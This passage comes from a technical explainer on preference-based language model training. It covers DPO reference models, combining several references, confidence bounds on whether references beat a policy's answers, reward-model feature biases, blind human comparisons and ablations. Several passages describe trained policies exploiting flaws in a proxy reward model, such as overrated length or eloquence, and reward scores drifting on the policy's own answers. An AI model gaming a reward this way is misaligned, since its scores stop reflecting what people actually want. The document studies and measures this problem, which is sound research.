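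Suppose that the reference model produces a good answer a millionth as often as a mediocre one. Under the exact solution, the good answer needs a reward lead of $13.8\beta$ for the policy to produce both equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the required lead is 1.4, which corresponds to labelers preferring the good answer 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, it is 13.8, which is practically out of reach. If the policy generates its own training pairs, the good answer will also rarely appear in the data.

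Cha and Cho add that DPO's gradient nearly vanishes for such pairs, since a very negative reference margin makes the weight close to zero even when the policy margin is about zero. This is premature satisfaction again, but it begins late, because the weight is 0.5 at the start of training and a policy whose margin has reached zero already produces the good answer as often as the bad one.

They first tested the idea with points on a plane, where the true distribution has eight clusters and the goal is to produce points from one of them. A model with six clusters represented the large model, and a distilled model with three or four clusters represented the small one. Over 20 random starts, aligning the larger model before distilling it gave higher and steadier rewards than distilling first, both with DPO and with two reinforcement learning algorithms.

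A test with the SmolLM2 language models, at 360 and 135 million parameters, showed an effect in the same direction over three runs. It is weaker evidence about reference models, because the order of the steps determines both which model gets the preference training and which is the reference. Training the small model with each of the two references would separate these effects. The target model also favoured high-probability sentences, so the rewarded behaviour was typical text rather than rare behaviour that distillation would have removed.

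### Combining several reference models

If one reference model misses some good answers, adding others seems a natural solution. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives what happens when the objective has a KL penalty for each of $K$ references, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one. The log-probabilities of the references enter the penalties as a weighted sum, so the exact solution is

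$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \Big[\prod_{i=1}^{K}\pi_{\text{ref},i}(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}\Big]\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The references act as one model whose probabilities are a weighted geometric mean of theirs. In DPO, the combined reference margin is the weighted average of the separate margins. Two equally weighted references with margins of −20 and +10 are equivalent to a single reference with a margin of −5, so a reference that ranks a pair correctly can partly offset one that doesn't.

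A geometric mean of several references is a poor way to add diversity, which the paper's introduction gives as a reason for using them. If one reference gives an answer a probability of 10% and the other 0.001%, their geometric mean is 0.1%, before rescaling to make all the probabilities sum to one. The ordinary average is about 5%. A very low probability under one reference can therefore nearly rule out an answer, and adding a distilled model to a broad one would suppress the answers that the distilled model has lost. An earlier approximation that the paper improves on gives an even lower value, 0.002%. Penalising the KL divergence in the other direction, from each reference to the policy, leads to the ordinary average and would preserve the answer. The paper's contribution is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether several references would improve a real language model.

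### Strength, similarity and correct ranking

The experiments favour different properties of the reference model, partly because most of them change more than one at a time.

| Result | Property that best explains it |
|---|---|
| HyPO's gain over DPO with the same reference | Correct ranking of the training pairs, perhaps mixed with length |
| Stronger references for Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B | Strength, but only in a model similar to the policy |
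| Pre-DPO's gain over one round | Strength, in a reference with the same origin as the policy |
| IRPO's mixed results | Little effect of correct ranking when the reference margins are small |
| Alignment before distillation | Some probability for good answers, mixed with model size |

Llama-3-70B was by far the strongest reference but made Mistral-7B worse, so strength alone is clearly not enough. Strength seems to matter more when the reference and the policy were trained from the same supervised model. In three of Pan and colleagues' four settings, the stronger of the two first-round models led to the better final policy.

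The effect of correct ranking is more complicated than the idea of premature satisfaction suggests. Yuan and colleagues also ran HyPO on Llama-3-8B with a stronger reference model, which ranked 45% of pairs wrongly, and the win rate rose from 28.8% to 33.2%. HyPO ignores negative reference margins, so the stronger reference can only have helped through positive ones. A positive reference margin keeps a pair's weight high even after the policy ranks it correctly, as with the pair at +5 and +20. This extra weight therefore seems useful, at least when the reference model is good. Adding the same constant to every reference margin instead raised the win rate only to 29.3%, so most of the benefit came from differences in the margins between pairs.

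## How to check whether references point towards the true reward

Developers never observe the true weights $\phi^*$, but they can still test reference responses with anything from a short calculation to a series of training runs. A test that takes more compute doesn't always give stronger evidence. The useful comparison is between the references' reward and a policy's, because whether the references' own reward is positive depends on an arbitrary zero point.

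### Why the proxy reward can't settle the question

The obvious test is to score the references and the policy's answers with the reward model and see which are higher. With $g$ again as the average features of the policy's answers, the result is

$$(z_{\text{ref}}-g)\cdot\hat\phi \;=\; \underbrace{(z_{\text{ref}}-g)\cdot\phi^*}_{\text{true lead}} \;+\; \underbrace{(z_{\text{ref}}-g)\cdot(\hat\phi-\phi^*)}_{\text{error}}.$$

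Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0)$ and the estimated weights are $(1, 0.5)$, so the reward model wrongly rewards the second feature, which might be length. If the references have average features $(1, 0)$ and the policy's answers have average features $(0.6, 1.4)$, the references score 0.4 higher on average under the true reward, but the policy's answers score 0.3 higher under the reward model.

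Training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so the reward model increasingly understates how much better the references are than the policy's responses. If developers picked the references because the reward model scored them highly, it can overstate the difference instead.

Reward models do reward features that nobody asked for. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, studied a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant before and after training on Anthropic HH. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the dialogues for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was supposed to teach, and the other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature adds to the score:

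$$r(x_i,y) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ has feature } \tau] + \text{error}.$$

The constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs each prompt's arbitrary offset. Before training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text. After training, it scored 2.09 points higher. Eloquent text still scored 0.81 points extra, down from 1.40.

Developers can use the same regression on their references. If the references are eloquent 30 percentage points more often than the policy's answers, eloquence alone adds about 0.24 to the references' lead in proxy reward. The method covers only features that someone thought to list, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

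Another easy test is to rewrite the references in the policy's style, without changing their meaning, and score them again. If they scored higher than the policy's answers before the rewrite but not after, the difference was probably due to style. Revel and colleagues had a language model change the tone of 1% of the dialogues without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with people's choices fell from 74% to 71%. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls it "preference instability" when a rewrite with the same meaning reverses a reward model's preference.

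### A confidence bound on the references' lead

A better calculation takes the reward model's uncertainty into account. It asks how small the references' lead could be under any weights that fit the comparisons:

$$L = (z_{\text{ref}}-g)\cdot\hat\phi \;-\; b\,\|z_{\text{ref}}-g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The calculation has four steps:

1. Set aside some comparisons that played no part in training the reward model or the policy. Keep the reward model's features fixed and refit the weights $\hat\phi$ on these comparisons.
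2. Sample the policy's answers to a few hundred new prompts and average their features to get $g$. Do the same with the references to get $z_{\text{ref}}$.
3. Build $\Sigma$ from the feature differences between the preferred and rejected answers in the set-aside comparisons.
4. Calculate $L$, and also the upper bound, which adds the uncertainty instead of subtracting it.

The fresh comparisons matter because training has already pushed the policy towards answers that the old estimate overrates. If the same comparisons determine both the policy and the weights, the usual formula for a single direction no longer applies.

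The table uses the earlier two-feature example, with $\hat\phi = (1, 0.5)$, $b = 1$, and 0.01 and 1 on the diagonal of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Every reference has features $(0.5, 3)$.

| Policy's average features | Estimated lead of the references | Uncertainty | Lower bound $L$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 2.8) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| (0.2, 0) | 1.80 | 3.00 | −1.20 | 4.80 |
| (2.2, 0) | −0.20 | 3.00 | −3.20 | 2.80 |
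| (1, 3) | −0.50 | 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.45 |

If the assumptions hold, a positive $L$ means that the references are better than the policy on average. A negative $L$ is not enough to show that they are worse; the upper bound must also be below zero, as it is for the policy at $(1, 3)$. For the policy at $(0.2, 0)$, for example, the references have by far the largest estimated lead in the table, but the comparisons provide too little information about the second feature to confirm it.

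Worse references can still be useful. In the earlier example, adding these references led to a better policy than the one at $(2.2, 0)$ because of their coverage, a benefit the bound can't measure.

When the interval includes zero, more comparisons are needed. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that labelers should spend their time on pairs whose interval includes zero, even if other intervals are wider, because an interval entirely above zero already shows which answer is better. For the policy at $(0.2, 0)$, the uncertainty has to fall from 3.0 to below 1.8. This would take about 2.8 times as many comparisons of the same kind, or fewer if the new pairs differ mainly in the second feature.

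Zhao and Jun also state a formula for the interval from earlier work. For a feature difference $v$, the error in $v\cdot\hat\phi$ is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$2.4\,\|v\|_{H^{-1}}\sqrt{\log\frac{2(2+n)}{\delta}}, \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top.$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature difference in comparison $i$, $p_i$ is the true probability that the labeler chooses the first answer, and $n$ is the number of distinct comparisons. Comparisons with $p_i$ near one half count most because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest there. With 65,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, the interval extends about 9 standard errors in each direction, while the usual large-sample interval extends about 2.

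The formula also requires that no single comparison have too much influence on the estimate, and this limit becomes stricter as the number of features grows. Language models can't realistically meet this condition, which requires more than 80,000 comparisons for ten features and at least 7.7 billion for 4,096. Developers could compress the features first, but this might discard the ones that matter. For a real reward model, $L$ is therefore a useful warning sign rather than a guarantee. It also accounts only for random error in the weights, so it can't reveal a bias that all the labelers share.

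### When training also learns the features

The bound assumes that the features are correct and only the weights are uncertain. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a network has to learn both. In its simplified setting, a vector $x$ of Gaussian random numbers represents a prompt and answer, and the true reward is $\sigma^*(\theta^*\cdot x)$, where the curve $\sigma^*$ and the direction $\theta^*$ are unknown. The network's first layer has to find $\theta^*$, and its last layer then fits $\sigma^*$.

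Their bound on the policy's lost reward has one term that shrinks as the last layer gets more data and another that doesn't. The second term depends on the number of neurons and how far the learned directions are from $\theta^*$. A confidence interval for the last-layer weights can therefore become very narrow around the wrong value. For example, if the features don't distinguish true claims from false ones, no number of comparisons will make $L$ reflect the truthfulness of the references.

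The second lesson is that a reward model with a small error on the reference model's answers can still lead to a bad policy. Higuchi and colleagues show that this can happen because training multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model gives one bad answer 0.1% of the time. The answer's true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it 2. Every other answer has a true reward of 0, and the reward model also gives it 0. The reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers is then only 0.009. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the reward model gives the bad answer 5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, it does so 75% of the time.

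Higuchi and colleagues instead bound the lost reward by the error under a distribution that favours high-reward answers. Their bound gets worse when an imperfect proxy determines which answers count as high-reward. The analysis assumes noisy numerical rewards rather than comparisons, so its rates don't directly apply to preference training. But it supports testing the reward model on answers from the trained policy, since a model that does well on the original dataset may still be inaccurate on those answers.

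### What existing preference labels can show

Many methods use the preferred answer from each pair as the reference. The existing labels are limited evidence of that reference's quality, because they only record which answer in the pair was better. Both answers may be bad, or they may be nearly the same.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an independent reward model to check five public DPO datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the preferred answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The exception was a dataset of programming answers, where mistakes are easier to spot. A second reward model led to similar conclusions.

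Djuhera and colleagues describe the disputed pairs as misaligned, but the reward model could be wrong instead. Agreement of 70–80% is about what careful labels might produce, judging by how often the researchers in the Reddit project agreed with one another. Revel and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations are partly true. Their reward model disagreed with people on 26% of HH pairs after training. It had agreed with them before training on some of these, which made up 8% of all pairs. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs, which suggests that many choices were close. Where the reward model disagreed with people both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo usually agreed with the reward model. The labels could be wrong, or the two models could have the same bias.

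Removing disputed pairs is not enough to fix a dataset, because it can also remove the kinds of task that the policy needs. Djuhera and colleagues first combined the five datasets, keeping only pairs that had good prompts and for which the reward model's preference matched the label. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks with this filtered mixture, compared with 54.0 with the best original dataset, and its scores on coding and instruction following fell. Adding about 20,000 pairs to restore the balance of tasks raised the average to 56.0.

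Agreement figures also depend on the pairs in the test. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines alignment with a set of preferences as the probability that a model scores the preferred answer higher:

$$A = P\big(S(x,y_w) > S(x,y_l)\big).$$

"Reference" in the title means the set of preferences, not a reference response. Li used the average log-probability per token as the score $S$ and tested Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Agreement rose from 61% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest instruction-tuned model. It was high on code but lower on adversarial prompts, refusals and other safety questions.

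A single figure for a reward model, or for a DPO reference model, can hide poor performance on the pairs that matter. A test of whether references are better than a policy's answers should use pairs that each contain a reference and an answer from that policy.

### Blind comparison by people

The most direct test is to have people compare the references with the policy's answers. Raters see a prompt with both responses, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the better one. For deciding whether to use the references at all, the right comparison is with the policy trained with the baseline objective, because the supervised starting model is weaker and being preferred to its answers proves less.

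Suppose the references win 120 of 200 comparisons, each on a different prompt. The win rate is 60%, and its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{200}} = 0.068,$$

or about 7 percentage points. The range of 53% to 67% excludes 50%, so the references probably do win more often than they lose. If their lead is the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry model converts this range into a reward lead of between 0.13 and 0.70.

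Li gives more cautious sample sizes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true win rate is. A margin of 10 points takes 185 comparisons, 5 points takes 738, and 2 points takes 4,612. As Li points out, these sample sizes account only for sampling error, not for unreliable labels or unrepresentative prompts.

The comparisons also have to be independent. If the 200 judgements come from five raters on each of 40 prompts, and verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error grows from 7 to 10 points and the references' lead is no longer clear.

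A win rate can also hide large losses. Suppose the references' reward is 1.1 higher than the policy's on 80% of prompts but 6 lower on the rest, perhaps because some references answer the wrong question. They would still win 60% of comparisons, but their average reward would be 0.32 lower than the policy's. Asking raters how much better the winner is, and reading the worst losses, would reveal this problem.

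Length or polish can sway even raters who don't know the source of each response, and the style of a human-written answer may reveal its source. Reporting the win rate separately for pairs of similar length helps to control for length. For technical subjects, raters need enough expertise to recognise errors, or they may prefer a reference that is fluent but wrong.

### A simulation with a known reward

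The true reward is unobserved, so the gold-model simulation described earlier uses an invented reward in its place. Developers can test references by running the simulation with and without them and comparing the two policies' gold scores.

The simulation can also test the confidence bound. At each checkpoint, developers can use the gold model to measure the references' actual lead, check how often it falls inside the interval, and adjust $b$. Zhang and colleagues did a similar check for the uncertainty of individual answers, using samples saved every 10 steps. Checkpoints from one run resemble one another, so a convincing test of $b$ needs several runs.

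The simulation tests the training method rather than the references. The gold model's scores define what counts as good, so if it gives low scores to human-written answers that people like, the references will look bad. If the gold model and the proxy share a weakness, such as overrating long answers, the policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score. Simulated labels may also be less noisy than real ones. A sensible safeguard is to score the pairs from the blind comparison with the gold model and check whether its rankings match people's judgments.

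### Training with worse references on purpose

References that are better than the policy's responses may still not improve training. To find out whether they do, developers need to run an ablation in which they change only the references and train again. AdvPO compared training with and without references, but testing two more conditions would help explain any gain.

| References used in training | What stays the same | What it means if the policy is as good as with the real references |
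|---|---|---|
| None | Prompts, preference data and settings | The references add nothing |
| Real references, shuffled among prompts | The texts, including their style and length | The benefit comes from style or from a side effect of the training code |
| Weaker references in the same style | The match between prompt and reference | The references' quality matters little, at least over this range |

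To make the weaker references, developers could have a language model add factual errors or leave out a key point while keeping the length and tone. A blind comparison should confirm that people find them worse. Using answers from a much smaller model is easier, but it changes style, length and quality at once, so a drop in performance would be hard to explain. In DPO, the equivalent of shuffling is to give each pair the reference margin of another pair. This keeps the spread of margins the same, but the margins no longer carry information about individual pairs.

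Under GRPO with plain subtraction, the reference's score cancels out, so the ablation's four conditions should give about the same policy. If they don't, the cause is probably chance or a step in the code such as clipping.

The runs also need the same effective KL penalty. Changing the references can change this penalty if the method rescales rewards. Researchers can avoid mistaking a weaker penalty for a better reference by comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, or by tuning $\beta$ separately for each condition.

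Small gains take many test prompts to detect. If the true gain from AdvPO's references on Anthropic HH is the 6 points measured, and ties are as common as in that test, an experiment would need nearly 1,500 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Extra prompts don't account for random variation between training runs, so each condition also needs several runs.

### Repeating the comparison during training

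References that beat the policy at the start of training may later stop doing so. Suppose they win 120 of 200 comparisons at first and 84 of 200 at a later checkpoint. The drop from 60% to 42% is more than three standard errors, so the policy has clearly improved relative to the references. It is less certain that the policy is now better than they are. The usual 95% interval, 42% plus or minus 7 points, is entirely below 50%, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. With five checks, using a 99% interval for each keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less. That interval is 42% plus or minus 9 points, which includes 50%.

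The next step depends on the method. A similarity reward now pulls the policy towards worse answers, so it needs better references, such as the policy's own answers that people rate highest. With a log-sigmoid reward, the reference score may have become too low to encourage further improvement. The references can stay in pessimistic training if they still help with coverage.

The same 200 comparisons can also test the reward model. If it gives the raters' preferred answer the higher score 75% of the time at first and 55% later, its scores are becoming unreliable on the policy's current answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's answers the "reward-model generalization gap". It recommends tracking accuracy on held-out pairs, monitoring calibration and reading the answers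 with extreme rewards.

Recent experiments show why accuracy on a fixed dataset is not enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained language model judges on answers from either the policy's own model or two others. All the judges improved on validation data similar to their training data, but those trained on other models' answers didn't improve results on the downstream task. A wide score gap between preferred and rejected answers can also be misleading. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, the dataset with the largest average gap had prompts on which the reward model struggled to score the policy's answers consistently.

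*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tracked policies with gold ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. One policy, trained with a judge that had received extra training, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge had reached 542. A single test would have favoured the trained judge at the first policy's peak but the off-the-shelf judge at the end.

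Reward models don't always fail in this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four other models and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. Across 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of growing overestimation. These questions had an answer key and training lasted only 100 steps, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit the judge than it would have in a longer run on open-ended tasks.
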